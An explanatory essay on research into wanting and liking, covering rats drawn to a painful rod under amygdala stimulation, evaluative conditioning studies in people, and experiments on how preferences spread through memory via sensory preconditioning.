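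Flinching is a reflex, so it cannot show exactly how unpleasant a shock was. Warlow and colleagues accept that some rats' mouths may have been partly numb. The three rats that worked hardest for the light chewed the shock rod for an average of 140 seconds, compared with 31 for rats that did not work for it. Numbness could explain the difference, but so could a stronger attraction to both the light and the rod. Complete numbness would have made the shock rod feel like the harmless one, which the rats never chewed.

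### Wanting without liking

The remaining explanation is that stimulation made the rats want the rod itself. Berridge and his colleagues call this kind of wanting incentive salience. It draws an animal towards something and makes cues for it attractive, whether or not the animal enjoys it. The shock rod is a more extreme case than the dopamine experiments with food, because the rats seemed to want something that gave them no pleasure.

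Neither shock-rod experiment measured pleasure directly, so the evidence that rats sought the rod without liking it is indirect. Warlow and colleagues cite an earlier study in which stimulating the central amygdala made rats pursue sugar more, but didn't increase the facial movements they make when they like a taste. Fraser and colleagues found that stimulation made rats drink in more bouts but rarely made the bouts longer. Longer bouts indicate a better taste, so this suggests that stimulation mainly affected the rats' motivation.

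The evidence from brain activity is more ambiguous. Rats that sought the shock rod had more Fos, a marker of neural activity, in areas involved in pursuing rewards. Rats that pursued sugar or cocaine showed a similar pattern. Control rats that avoided the rod had more Fos in areas linked to fear and pain. But some of the reward areas contain sites where drugs can increase pleasure, so activity there does not show that the rats wanted the rod without liking it.

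People can also pursue a drug without reporting any pleasure from it. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes an experiment in which cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. The users said both buttons delivered a placebo and often insisted they had tried them equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more. They may have felt a slight pleasure without noticing it, but they were evidently not choosing cocaine because of a pleasure they could identify.

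#### Why the shock might help

It is strange that the shocks seemed to add to the rod's appeal. Warlow and colleagues suggest that sugar, cocaine and painful shocks all activate the brain's motivational circuits to begin with, and that stimulation then combines with this activity to produce a much stronger effect. In a simplified form,

strength of motivation = activity caused by the thing × effect of stimulation

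A harmless rod causes little activity, so the product stays small. This would explain why the light did not make that rod attractive, but not why rats approached the painful rod instead of fleeing from it. To explain why they approached it, Warlow and colleagues have to rely on the differences between the painful rod and the inescapable foot shocks.

#### The rod as an end

The rats did not seem to want the shocks. They brought their faces and paws close to the rod and sometimes appeared to hold a paw back before touching it. Warlow and colleagues therefore distinguish "wanting what hurts" from "wanting to be hurt". If the rats wanted neither the shock nor the light, it is not obvious what else they could have been using the rod to get.

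The rats may therefore have wanted the rod for its own sake. This would be a problem for psychological hedonists if their theory applied to rats. A hedonist could reply that being drawn to an object is not the same as having it as a goal. The barrier test is some evidence against this reply, because the rats took a new route to reach a rod that was mostly hidden. However, the test doesn't show what they expected to get from the rod.

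### When the light went off

The attraction depended heavily on continued stimulation. Nguyen and Berridge left the light off on the fourth day while the rod still gave shocks. The number of shocks fell to about 22% of its earlier level in rats with general stimulation, and to less than 15% in D1 rats. When the light returned on the fifth day, both groups again received more than 11 shocks on average. The rats had therefore not acquired a preference for the rod strong enough to persist without stimulation.

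Some learned attraction may have remained. With the light off, rats in the general-stimulation group still touched the rod more than controls did. The researchers also tested cues associated with the rod without the light. D1 rats made 35 pokes on the day they could hear the rod's sound, compared with 17 on the day they could hear a safe sound. However, they poked just as often into a hole that produced no sound, so they had not learned how to obtain the sound. In a 15-minute test, they spent 571 seconds in a chamber scented with the odour from under the rod and 329 seconds in one with an odour from home. Both cues had also accompanied the light, so their appeal could have come from the light.

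Turning off the light changed the state of the rats' brains and removed something they might have been approaching the rod to get, so it is not a clean revaluation test. An experimenter could separate these effects by training rats in the usual way and then leaving the light on throughout a session. Rats that had approached the rod to get the light would no longer need to, whereas rats drawn to the rod whenever their central amygdala was active should keep returning.

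Both shock-rod experiments came from the same laboratory, and some of their comparisons had only four or five rats per group. The laser also activated many cells at once, at moments the experimenters chose, so it is unclear whether ordinary brain activity could produce such a strong attraction to something painful.

Nguyen and Berridge mention two cases without artificial stimulation. In one, people who had said they would pay to avoid an electric shock later pressed a button to shock themselves when left alone with nothing to do for 15 minutes. One participant did so 190 times. Boredom may explain this behaviour better than attraction to the shock. In the other case, which is a closer parallel, rat pups less than ten days old come to prefer an odour that has accompanied shocks. By 21 days old, pups given the same pairing learn to avoid the odour.

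## Pictures and faces: liking changed by pairing in people

The rats that kept returning to the shock rod seemed to want it without enjoying it. Evaluative conditioning, by contrast, changes liking. A person's liking for a neutral thing rises or falls because it appeared with something she already liked or disliked. Gast and Rothermund, in *I Like It Because I Said That I Like It*, give the example of people who love the scent of a sun oil they used on a beach holiday.

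Walther (2002) contrasts this with experiments in which a tone comes before a shock, and people learn to expect the shock. Someone who opens the sun oil at home in January may enjoy the smell without expecting to be on a beach. Baeyens and De Houwer (1995) pointed to two findings that seemed to distinguish evaluative conditioning from learning what to expect. People could apparently acquire a liking without noticing which things were paired, and the liking did not fade when the pairings stopped. Researchers have since disputed both findings.

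### A typical experiment

A participant first rates a large set of photographs, perhaps 70 faces. The faces she rated most neutral become the cues, and those she liked and disliked most become the outcomes. A computer then shows each cue next to an outcome for a few seconds, several times. Half of the cues appear with liked faces and half with disliked ones. Afterwards the participant rates the cues again.

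In *Ease of Retrieval in Evaluative Conditioning* (2025), Ingendahl, Höhs and Pulm showed people made-up brand logos with pleasant and unpleasant words for 2.5 seconds at a time. They later asked people to rate each brand from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive).

The effect is the difference between the average ratings of the two sets of cues. Participants see both sets equally often, so the difference can't be explained just by people's tendency to like a face more after seeing it repeatedly. Suppose cues shown with liked faces have an average rating of 4.4, cues shown with disliked faces average 3.6, and the ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5. The effect is then 0.8 points, or 0.8 ÷ 1.5 = 0.53 standard deviations.

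Participants may guess what the experimenter expects and rate the cues to match. Many researchers therefore add an indirect measure of liking, such as affective priming. A cue flashes just before a word like "joy" or "war", and the participant sorts the word as good or bad as fast as she can. People usually respond faster when the cue and the word are both good or both bad. If a cue speeds up her responses to good words more than to bad ones, she has presumably come to like it.

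### How large the change is

Hofmann, De Houwer and colleagues pooled 214 studies in *Evaluative conditioning in humans* (2010) and found an average effect of 0.52 standard deviations, about the same as in the example above. Roughly 70% of the variation between studies reflected real differences rather than chance, so the size of the effect depends heavily on how researchers run the experiment. The effect was larger among people who knew the pairings, and when the outcomes stayed on the screen long enough for people to see them consciously. It was also larger in ratings than in indirect measures.

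Other researchers have tried to use pairing to change attitudes and behaviour that matter outside the laboratory, such as those involving alcohol, unhealthy food or racism. *Evaluative conditioning interventions* (2025) combined 505 results from 23,845 participants in such studies. The average effect was only 0.21 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who received the intervention would have about a 56% chance of scoring better than a randomly chosen person who did not. With an effect of 0.52, the chance would be about 64%.

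The figure of 0.21 combines effects on attitudes, intentions and behaviour, so it does not estimate the change in behaviour alone. Effects on attitudes and behaviour were larger than effects on stated intentions. This is a little surprising, since one might expect a new liking to affect people's plans before their actions. Perhaps people answer questions about their intentions by weighing reasons for and against, which the pairings don't change. Effects were also larger immediately after the intervention than after a delay, so some of the change may wear off before it makes much difference to people's lives.

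In these studies, indirect measures showed larger effects than ratings, the reverse of what Hofmann and colleagues found, possibly because laboratory experiments mostly use cues people have no opinion about. Most adults already have considered opinions about alcohol, and a few pairings may not be enough to change their ratings.

The true average may be lower than 0.21, because the review found some evidence of publication bias, in which studies with weak or null results are less likely to be published. This evidence remained after the review adjusted for other important differences between the studies, but the studies varied too much for a firm conclusion about the bias. The review calls evaluative conditioning "minimally efficient" at changing attitudes and behaviour.

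### When the outcome stops appearing

Baeyens, Crombez and colleagues (1988) reported in *Once in Contact Always in Contact* that evaluative conditioning resists extinction. If liking followed the Rescorla–Wagner rule, extinction should return a cue almost to neutral.

*Resistance to extinction in evaluative conditioning* describes two experiments that measured both expectation and dislike. Participants learned that a cue came before an electric shock, and then saw the cue without the shock. The skin-conductance response to the cue, which reflects sweating, weakened, so their bodies had apparently stopped preparing for a shock. But affective priming showed that they disliked the cue as much as before.

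Not every experiment has found such persistence. *The influence of extinction and counterconditioning procedures on operant evaluative conditioning* (Hughes, Mattavelli and colleagues, 2020) notes that many earlier studies found little or no change in liking after extinction, while others found a clear reduction. In Hofmann and colleagues' pooled results, the effect was smaller after extinction but still substantial.

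Gawronski, Gast and De Houwer (2015), in *Is evaluative conditioning really resistant to extinction?*, looked for the source of the disagreement in three experiments with 784 participants. After the pairings, some participants rated the cues both before and after extinction, and others only after. Extinction reduced the effect of the pairings on ratings only among participants who had also rated the cues before extinction. It did not reduce the effect on affective priming in either group. The results were the same whether the cue and outcome appeared together or one after the other, and whether each cue had one outcome or several.

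Gawronski and colleagues conclude that extinction changed how people expressed their judgements but not their underlying liking. For example, someone who has rated a face as likeable, then sees it alone many times and has to rate it again, may think she should take the new presentations into account. If so, measuring liking before and after extinction may help produce a decline in the ratings. However, their conclusion depends partly on finding no change in priming, which usually shows smaller effects than ratings and so could miss a modest loss of liking.

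Lasting likes and dislikes may not require a special kind of learning. A person who notices that a cue no longer comes with shocks can stop expecting them and still remember that it used to. If she dislikes the cue because of that memory, seeing it without a shock gives her little reason to stop disliking it. Hughes and colleagues similarly suggest that liking depends mainly on whether two things have occurred together, rather than on how reliably one predicts the other.

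Counterconditioning can be more effective than extinction at changing a learned liking. The experimenter first pairs a cue with something pleasant, then with something unpleasant, and people's ratings follow the newer pairings. But Hughes and colleagues found that preferences learned in a more complicated way generally survived both procedures. In their seven studies, 1,071 participants made key presses that linked neutral items to pleasant or unpleasant ones.

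### When the outcome changes in worth

A liking that survives extinction might still depend on the outcome's current value. Gast and Rothermund's first experiment shows how to run a revaluation test with faces.

The final sample was 48 students, who imagined that they had just started work at a new company. They saw photographs of eight male colleagues, four likeable and four unlikeable, and read three statements about each, such as that he always listens to other people's problems. These colleagues were the outcomes. The students then saw eight neutral strangers, each shown eight times next to the same colleague. Next, the experimenters told the students that some of the earlier information was unreliable and gave them three new statements about each colleague. For half of the colleagues, the new statements contradicted the old ones. The strangers did not appear during this stage. Finally,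 the experimenters measured how much the students liked the strangers, first with affective priming and then with ratings.

If a student's liking for a stranger depends on her current opinion of his colleague, it should have changed when that opinion did, but if she stored the liking during the pairings, it should have stayed the same.

Gast and Rothermund modelled their experiment on work by Walther, Gawronski and colleagues (2009). *Changing likes and dislikes through the back door* found that liking for a cue changes when the value of its paired outcome changes. The change in liking was larger when a good outcome turned bad than when a bad one turned good, so a liking acquired through pairing may be easier to undo than a dislike. The change was stable over time and did not depend on whether people could remember the new information. In a third experiment, changes in people's opinions of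 the cues accompanied changes in their opinions of the outcomes. Baeyens and his colleagues, also using pictures, had reported in 1992 that liking for the cue depended similarly on the outcome's value.

Baeyens's group got a different result when they tried a revaluation test with flavours in 1998. Participants drank solutions that combined a flavour with Tween, which tastes unpleasant. The researchers then gave them a solution with ten times as much Tween. This should have made Tween seem worse, but participants showed no sign of disliking the flavour more than before.

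Gast and Rothermund suggest that an unpleasant taste is more likely than a picture to prompt an immediate reaction, and that this reaction can become attached directly to the flavour. Their experiments test whether reactions can become attached in this way. In the first, the students had to press a key for each pair of faces to show whether their impression of the two people was positive or negative. Their liking for the strangers then did not follow the change in the colleagues. In the second, the students gave no such judgements, and their liking did follow the change. In the third, the researchers removed the liked and disliked outcomes and required people to give a positive or negative response to each neutral item, which was enough to change how much they liked the items.

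So expressing a liking can help to create one, and the new liking may no longer depend on whatever prompted it. The students may have linked the stranger's face directly to a reaction, but they may instead have formed an opinion of the stranger himself when they judged each pair. Learning later that his colleague was unpleasant would give them no particular reason to revise that opinion. The crucial comparison is also between separate experiments, so other differences between them could have contributed to the result.

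### Links between things, or beliefs about them

Psychologists disagree about what people learn from the pairings. Some think the mind automatically links the cue to the outcome, so that seeing one brings to mind the other and some of the feeling that goes with it. Others propose a link from the cue straight to the feeling or reaction. Neither link records how the cue and the outcome are related.

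On propositional accounts, people instead form a belief about how the cue relates to the outcome and use it when they judge the cue. The belief might be that the cue predicts the outcome, causes it or is its opposite (Ingendahl, Woitzel and colleagues, 2023, *From Deviant Likes to Reversed Effects*). Dual-process accounts allow for both automatic links and beliefs. On a further account, implicit misattribution, people mistake the feeling the outcome gives them for a reaction to the cue. This should work best when they haven't noticed where the feeling comes from.

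Telling people how two things are related should help distinguish these accounts. Suppose a woman repeatedly sees a stranger next to a man she likes. All the accounts predict that she will like the stranger more if she learns that the two are friends, but their predictions differ if she learns that they are enemies.

| What she learns | Must she notice the pairings? | If the stranger is the liked man's enemy | If she later stops liking the man |
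|---|---|---|---|
| A link from the stranger to the man | No | She likes the stranger more | She likes a friend or an enemy of his less |
| A link from the stranger to her own reaction | No | She likes the stranger more | Her liking stays the same |
| A belief about how they are related | Yes | She likes the stranger less | She likes his friend less and his enemy more |

A dual-process account predicts mixed results. The woman might say she dislikes the enemy, because she has thought about what the relation implies, while an indirect measure such as affective priming might show slight liking.

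The belief-based predictions match what psychologists call cognitive balance, in which people like the enemies of those they dislike. But Langer, Walther and colleagues (2009), in *When linking is stronger than thinking*, concluded that this pattern can fail after people change their attitudes, because liking or disliking passes directly from one thing to another. For instance, if the woman came to dislike the man she had liked, balance would make her like his enemy more, whereas direct transfer would make her like the enemy less.

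People also come to dislike those who bring bad news. Ingendahl and colleagues mention this "kill-the-messenger" effect as an example of evaluative conditioning. An automatic link between the messenger and the news could explain why people dislike someone who only reported a disaster, but people may suspect, rightly or wrongly, that the messenger had something to do with it.

De Houwer (2007), in *A Conceptual and Theoretical Analysis of Evaluative Conditioning*, argues that different processes may produce the same change in liking on different occasions. This could explain why experiments conflict. He recommends asking when a condition such as awareness matters instead of whether it always does. The revaluation results fit this view well, since liking seems to change with the outcome's value in some procedures but not in others.

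### Noticing and remembering the pairings

If people come to like something without noticing what it was paired with, they cannot have reasoned from the pairings. The best-known evidence for liking formed this way comes from the surveillance task, which Olson and Fazio introduced in 2001. Moran, Hughes and colleagues repeated the task in 12 laboratories with 1,478 participants in *Incidental Attitude Formation via the Surveillance Task* (2021). Olson was one of the researchers, and he and Fazio advised on the design.

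Participants watched a rapid series of pictures and words, and pressed a key whenever they saw a particular Pokémon character. Among the items they could ignore, one unfamiliar Pokémon appeared 20 times with pleasant words or images, and another appeared 20 times with unpleasant ones. After filling in two unrelated questionnaires, participants chose between pairs of pictures as quickly as they could, and some of these choices involved the two Pokémon. The researchers then asked whether they had noticed a pattern in which items appeared together.

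Under Olson and Fazio's original rule, people count as aware only if they correctly describe both pairings without a prompt. When Moran and colleagues excluded the 9% of participants who did so, the others still slightly preferred the Pokémon that had appeared with pleasant things, by an average of 0.12 standard deviations. This supported the original finding, but some people classified as unaware under this rule may have noticed the pairings and not described them fully. Under three broader definitions of awareness, which excluded 28% to 49% of participants, the effect fell to between 0.03 and 0.05 and was no longer statistically significant. People who counted as aware under these definitions showed effects of 0.24 to 0.37.

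The results under the four definitions did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show that the choice of definition mattered. It therefore doesn't establish that the original effect came from people who had noticed the pairings. If there is any effect without awareness in this task, it is very small.

Moran and colleagues also found signs that published studies had exaggerated the effect. The average across 23 earlier studies was 0.20, but it fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant when they used a model that adjusts for publication bias. If the true effect is 0.12, the typical earlier study had only about a 14% chance of producing a significant result, but 48% of the published studies reported one. This suggests that many null results were never published.

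#### Problems with asking people what they remember

Questions about memory can overestimate or underestimate what people remember. For example, someone who likes a cue but has forgotten what it was paired with may infer from her liking that it was something pleasant. If she is right, researchers will wrongly count her as remembering the pairing.

Ingendahl and colleagues identified a bias that works the other way. Researchers usually assume that everyone likes a picture that most people like, but someone with a severe allergy may find a puppy unpleasant. If she sees a stranger with a puppy, she may come to dislike him and correctly remember that he appeared with something she found unpleasant. Under the standard test, her answer would be scored as a memory error, and her dislike would then count as evidence that people who don't remember a pairing don't acquire the expected liking. Ingendahl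 and colleagues corrected for this by accounting for how each participant felt about the pictures. In four experiments with 502 participants, they still found no evidence of evaluative conditioning without awareness.

Stahl, Bena and colleagues (2023), in *A conditional judgment procedure for probing evaluative conditioning effects*, gave participants two sets of buttons for judging each cue. If participants felt they remembered whether the cue had appeared with something pleasant or unpleasant, they used the first set to report the memory. If not, they used the second set to say whether they found the cue itself pleasant. Across three experiments, the researchers found no support for a change in liking when people felt they did not remember. Hütter and colleagues (2012) had found a small effect without memory, using a single set of buttons for both judgements, so they had to infer how often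 people were reporting a memory from the pattern across whole groups. Stahl and colleagues could see which kind of judgement each person made about each cue.

Whether people feel they remember a pairing when they judge a cue doesn't establish whether they noticed it at the time, because they might notice it and forget it, or take it in without much thought and recall it when asked. Other experimenters have interfered with learning, for example by showing the pairings too briefly for people to see consciously or by giving them another task that stops them from taking the pairings in. They too have mostly found no reliable effect on liking. Together with the memory studies, these results count against the idea that pairing usually changes liking without people's knowledge. They don't show that people reason about how the paired things are related, because people might just recall that a face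 appeared with something nice.

Research on timing also suggests that memory plays an important part. In three online experiments, Richter, in *The Role of Episodic Retrieval in Evaluative Conditioning*, found that people who had seen a cue with both good and bad things judged it by the most recent pairing if asked soon afterwards. After a longer delay, their judgements reflected whichever kind of pairing had been more frequent. If people stored a single value for the cue, that value would have to change during the delay without any new information. The change is easier to explain if people judge a cue by what they remember about it, because different memories may come to mind at different times.

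This is compatible with Walther and colleagues' finding that revaluation works even when people have forgotten the new information. A student may remember that a stranger appeared with a certain colleague and that she dislikes this colleague, but forget what he did to make her dislike him.

### Liking a face for its own sake

Gast and Rothermund note that some psychologists call learning "intrinsic" when it links a cue directly to a reaction, and "referential" when it links the cue to the outcome. These terms describe how people store the liking, not whether they like the cue as an end or as a means.

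If a person's liking for a cue comes from a direct link between the cue and a reaction, it no longer depends on the outcome. She can't then be valuing the cue as a means to that outcome, so her liking is probably intrinsic, if she really has one. But a link of this kind may not always amount to a liking. Someone who has repeatedly pressed the "positive" key for a face may simply have acquired a habit of responding positively to it, much as Twitmyer's students acquired a knee jerk.

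A link to the outcome makes the liking conditional, but doesn't make it instrumental. A student who likes a stranger because he appeared with a pleasant colleague isn't using him to reach the colleague, even if hearing something bad about the colleague would make her like him less. Similarly, a woman may value her grandmother's ring for its own sake, yet lose her attachment to it if she learns that it belonged to someone else. The sun oil is a harder case, because its owner might open the bottle to remember the holiday. If she lost interest in the scent once she had a better reminder, such as a film of the trip, that would suggest she had valued it as a means.

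If a person's liking comes from a belief, whether she likes something as a means or for its own sake depends on what she believes. Someone who thinks a brand of perfume will make her popular wants it as a means. Someone who decides that a stranger is probably kind, because kind people spend time with him, may like him for his own sake. She would revise her opinion if her evidence turned out to be wrong, but that wouldn't show she had liked him only for what he could do for her. On the misattribution account, she could also like him for his own sake, although she would be mistaken about what caused her feeling.

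Most of this evidence comes from ratings and quick judgements, so it gives only limited support to Schroeder's proposal that association can make someone want a thing for its own sake. A stronger test would measure whether people work to obtain the cue. For instance, an experimenter could pair a new scent with pictures that participants love, and later let them work for a bottle of it while they have free access to the pictures. Before working for the scent, some participants would learn something that spoiled the pictures for them. If these participants worked as hard as the others and still enjoyed the scent, they probably wanted it for itself.

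## Preferences that spread through memory

In evaluative conditioning, a person comes to like something because it appeared with something she already liked. Preferences can also spread to things that have never appeared with anything good. *Interactions between human orbitofrontal cortex and hippocampus support model-based inference* (Wang, Schoenbaum and Kahnt, 2020) gives the example of someone who tries a new restaurant because it has the same chef as one of her favourites. Her memory links the new restaurant to meals she enjoyed at the other one.

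Psychologists study how preferences spread through memory with a procedure called sensory preconditioning. *Integrating memories to guide decisions* (Shohamy and Daw, 2015) illustrates it with coloured shapes. People first see a blue square with a grey circle, and a yellow square with a white circle. They then learn, without seeing the squares, that the grey circle brings money and the white one brings nothing. When they later choose between the two squares, they often prefer the blue one, although neither square has ever brought a reward.

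Neither shape has any value when the two appear together, whereas in the fly experiments on second-order conditioning, the first odour already had a learned value when the second was paired with it. No reward comes or is expected in the first phase, so there is no prediction error, and the blue square is absent when the money arrives. The Rescorla–Wagner rule therefore gives the square a value of zero.

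Animals might instead respond to B and then treat any similar cue the same way. *The basolateral amygdala complex and perirhinal cortex represent focal and peripheral states* describes how researchers rule this out in rats. Rats freeze at a sound if it was first paired with a light and the light was then paired with a shock. They do not freeze if the sound and light were presented separately in the first stage, or if the light and shock were presented separately in the second.

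### Wimmer and Shohamy's experiment

In *Preference by Association*, Wimmer and Shohamy (2012) scanned people's brains during all three phases. Live Science's *Brain's Unconscious Bias Sways Decisions* reports 28 participants.

Bownds (2012), in *Mechanism of unconscious internal bias in our choices*, describes an experiment in which participants saw pairs of pictures, each consisting of a photograph of a face, scene or body part and an image of a circle. Participants had to look out for upside-down pictures, which gave them a reason to watch without being told to learn the pairs. Half of the circles were then followed by money. In the last phase, participants chose between two photographs, or between two circles, for a chance to win. They did not find out whether they had won until the end of the experiment, so they could not learn from their choices.

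Participants tended to choose photographs that had been paired with circles that brought money. This bias seems to have begun while they were learning about the circles. The photographs showed faces, scenes or body parts, which activate different visual areas, so the researchers could look for signs that a circle brought its photograph to mind. Early in the reward phase, circles activated the areas that respond to their paired photographs when participants went on to show the bias. Activity in the hippocampus also predicted the bias, as did the connection between memory and reward regions.

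These are correlations, so they don't establish that the photograph gained its value at that moment. Someone who had learned the pairs well might recall the photograph when she saw the circle, and later recall the circle when she chose between photographs. The later memory alone might have affected her choice.

*Temporal structure in associative retrieval* (Kurth-Nelson, Barnes and colleagues, 2015) reports that Wimmer and Shohamy's participants were not aware of the pairings when questioned afterwards. This is surprising because there is little evidence for evaluative conditioning without awareness, but the result may depend on how the researchers asked about the pairings.

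### The timing of the memory

Kurth-Nelson and colleagues repeated the task with magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields and can track changes over thousandths of a second. They used six photographs, each followed by its own abstract pattern. Three of the patterns then brought a reward on 14 of their 18 appearances, and the other three never did.

Participants strongly preferred the rewarded patterns, but as a group they showed no preference for the photographs paired with those patterns. Their liking for these photographs also did not change measurably more than their liking for the others. The procedure therefore does not reliably produce the spread of preference that Wimmer and Shohamy reported, even when people clearly learn which patterns bring rewards. Individual participants differed, however, so the researchers could ask whether those who favoured the indirectly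 rewarded photographs had retrieved them differently.

A photograph produced two distinct kinds of brain activity, about 200 and 400 milliseconds after it appeared. Only the later kind was similar for photographs of the same type, such as two faces. During the reward phase, the earlier kind partly returned 270 to 530 milliseconds after the paired abstract pattern appeared. The later kind partly returned about 70 milliseconds after the outcome, which came 3.5 seconds after the abstract pattern. The brain therefore seems to retrieve different aspects of a memory at different times. Only one of the two kinds of activity was related to the spread of preference, so bringing a photograph to mind may not be enough to make it more attractive.

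### The hippocampus and orbitofrontal cortex

Wang and colleagues gave 24 people a version of the task in which they predicted whether each cue would bring a dollar or nothing. The participants first learned 16 pairs of cues. The second cue later brought a dollar in eight of the pairs and nothing in the other eight. In the final test, participants predicted a dollar more often for the first cues of the rewarded pairs than for those of the unrewarded ones.

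Participants who recognised the pairs better in a later memory test also made this distinction more strongly (a correlation of 0.68). This looks more like deliberate inference than the unnoticed bias in Wimmer and Shohamy's experiment, perhaps because Wang and colleagues asked people for predictions. Participants also responded more slowly to the first cues than to the second, as one would expect if they had to infer the answer.

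While people learned the pairs, before either member had any value, brain activity for the two members became more alike in both the hippocampus and the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. In the final test, a computer program trained on brain responses to the second cues could tell from activity in the orbitofrontal cortex which of the first cues implied a reward, but it could not do so reliably from activity in the hippocampus. However, when Wang and colleagues tested the program on the second cues themselves, its accuracy did not differ significantly between the two regions, so the hippocampus may carry some of this information too.

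Experiments that switch cells off can show whether either region is necessary, which brain scans can't. Pinho, Ramon-Duaso and colleagues (2025), in *Dorsal hippocampus mediates light–tone associations in male mice*, presented mice with a light and a tone together, then gave them foot shocks with the light alone. Males later froze at both the light and the tone, but males that had first received the two at separate times froze only at the light. Females froze at the tone in either case, apparently because their fear had spread to cues in general, so the researchers used males to study the hippocampus.

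When Pinho and colleagues silenced the main excitatory cells of the dorsal (upper) hippocampus during the light–tone pairings, the mice no longer froze at the tone but still froze at the light. Silencing the same cells during the shocks, or just before the test with the tone, made no difference. These cells therefore seem necessary for linking the light to the tone, but not for using the link later. But freezing shows fear rather than choice, and mice might use other cells to spread a preference.

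The orbitofrontal cortex may be involved at more than one stage. In *Responding to preconditioned cues is devaluation sensitive and requires orbitofrontal cortex*, Hart, Sharpe and colleagues (2020) silenced part of this region while rats learned which neutral cues went together. The rats later learned normally that B brought food, but they did not respond more to A than to a control cue. Earlier work in the same laboratory had found that rats also need this region during the final test.

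### Value stored earlier or worked out at the choice

There are two main explanations of how A becomes attractive. In one, B brings A to mind while B is being rewarded, and the brain attaches the reward's value to the remembered A. In the other, A has no value until the choice, when it brings B to mind and B brings the reward to mind.

These explanations can predict the same choice. Suppose the reward is worth 1, B always brings it, and A and B are linked with a strength of 0.5. If the animal works out A's value when it chooses, it gets 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If it attached a value to A earlier, that value might also be 0.5. But if the reward later becomes worthless, the calculation gives 0.5 × 0 = 0, while a stored value would still be 0.5.

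This is the same distinction between computed and stored value as in the revaluation test, but the chain has an extra link, so A could also become connected to the reward itself instead of to a value. Ioannidou, Busquets-Garcia and colleagues (2021) describe the early process this way in *Neural Substrates of Incidental Associations and Mediated Learning*. To distinguish all three possibilities, an experimenter would need to devalue B in two ways, by spoiling the reward and by ending B's connection to it.

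| How A becomes attractive | If the reward loses its worth | If B stops bringing the reward |
|---|---|---|
| A gains a stored value while B is being rewarded | A stays attractive | A stays attractive |
| A gains a link to the reward while B is being rewarded | A loses its appeal | A stays attractive |
| The animal works from A to B to the reward when it chooses | A loses its appeal | A loses its appeal |

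Hart and colleagues let 13 rats that had completed the task normally eat the sugar pellets that B had predicted. To devalue the pellets for some of the rats, they injected those rats with lithium chloride straight afterwards, so that they associated the pellets with illness. They injected the others a day later. When A sounded again without food, the rats that had come to dislike the pellets went to the food cup less than the others during the first two presentations. The researchers found no sign that any part of the response was unaffected by devaluation.

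This is evidence against a stored value, but the rats could still have linked A directly to the pellets. The experiment was also small, and the basic effect in rats is modest. The difference between A and the control cue barely reached statistical significance in Hart and colleagues' 22 control rats and in the 21 rats in *Orbitofrontal neurons signal sensory associations underlying model-based inference*.

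Hart and colleagues also mention earlier fear studies in which animals responded less to A after researchers repeatedly presented B without the shock. This fits the idea that animals work out A's value when they encounter A. But if B brings A to mind when a shock follows, it may also do so when no shock follows, and A could then lose its stored value the same way it gained it. With people, an experimenter could largely avoid this problem by telling them that B no longer leads to a reward, without showing them B again.

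#### Evidence from people

In *Proactive and reactive construction of memory-based preferences* (2025), Nicholas, Daw and Shohamy looked for both processes in a single experiment. They scanned 39 people and checked whether memories of paired pictures returned during reward learning or during the final choice. Retrieval during learning was more common. Faster choices tended to be more accurate, although people who work out a value during the choice should need extra time to get it right. Choices were also more accurate when the evidence of retrieval was stronger for the learning stage than for the final choice.

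The pattern changed when two A pictures had led to the same B picture. Seeing B rewarded could then bring either A picture to mind, and the two memories would compete. In this condition, people seemed to rely more on retrieving memories when they chose, and they chose just as well. Shohamy and Daw point out that some values can hardly be worked out before a choice comes up. For example, a person offered tea jelly for the first time has to imagine it from what she knows of tea and jelly.

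Nicholas and colleagues acknowledge that early retrieval might strengthen the link between the pictures instead of attaching value to A. Their results are therefore compatible with Hart's results in rats. People may recall A while B is being rewarded and connect A to the reward, but not decide how much A is worth until they have to choose. Brain activity during reward learning cannot show whether they wait until then, and the experiment did not include a devaluation test.

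#### One memory instead of two

An animal may also remember A and B as a single thing, so that whatever it learns about B applies to A. *Excitotoxic lesions of the perirhinal cortex leave intact rats’ gustatory sensory preconditioning* suggests that this is more likely when the two appear at the same time, as the light and tone did for Pinho's mice. The researchers gave rats two tastes together and found evidence of this in a test result that a chain of associations could not explain.

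This could explain why very many pairings of A and B abolished the effect in experiments that Ioannidou and colleagues describe, even though more pairings should strengthen the link between the two cues. With enough experience, animals may learn to tell the cues apart and stop applying what they know about one to the other.

#### What A is wanted for

The rats that heard A went to the food cup, which suggests they expected food, not that they had come to like the sound. Wimmer and Shohamy's participants were choosing for money, so they may have picked a photograph as a means to that money, because it felt likely to win. Offering them copies to keep, with no money at stake, would better test whether they wanted the photograph for its own sake.

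### How choosing changes later choices

In all these experiments, researchers infer what a person or animal has learned from what it chooses or approaches. But making a choice can itself change what people prefer. Luettgau, Tempelmann and colleagues (2020), in *Decisions bias future choices by modifying hippocampal associative memories*, taught people to associate six kanji (characters used in Japanese writing) with three foods. Two kanji went with a food the participant liked a lot, two with one they liked moderately and two with one they liked little.

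In the first experiment, 40 people repeatedly chose between one of the high-value kanji and one of the middle-value kanji. No food appeared after these choices, so people learned nothing new about what the kanji led to. When they later chose among all six, they preferred the high-value kanji they had been choosing to the other high-value one, and chose the rejected middle-value kanji less often than the other middle-value one.

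In the second experiment, another 40 people chose between a middle-value and a low-value kanji. This time the middle-value kanji was usually the better option, and people later preferred it to another kanji of equal value. In a third experiment, 44 people saw it equally often against better and worse kanji, and the two effects seemed to cancel out. Simply seeing a kanji more often, or without its food, can't explain why its appeal rose in one experiment and fell in another.

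People often choose what they already like, so an experimenter can mistake an existing preference for an effect of choosing. Luettgau and colleagues largely avoided this by comparing each kanji with another that had led to the same food but had not appeared in the earlier choices.

They suggest that each choice brings the foods to mind and acts as a small learning trial. Choosing a kanji strengthens its link to its food, and rejecting one weakens the link. In a simplified version of their model,

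change in link for the chosen kanji = α(1 − link)

change in link for the rejected kanji = α(0 − link)

If both links start at 0.6 and α is 0.1, one choice raises the chosen kanji's link to 0.64 and lowers the other's to 0.54. In another experiment using brain scans, choices changed how the hippocampus represented the links between kanji and foods, and the size of the change was related to people's later bias.

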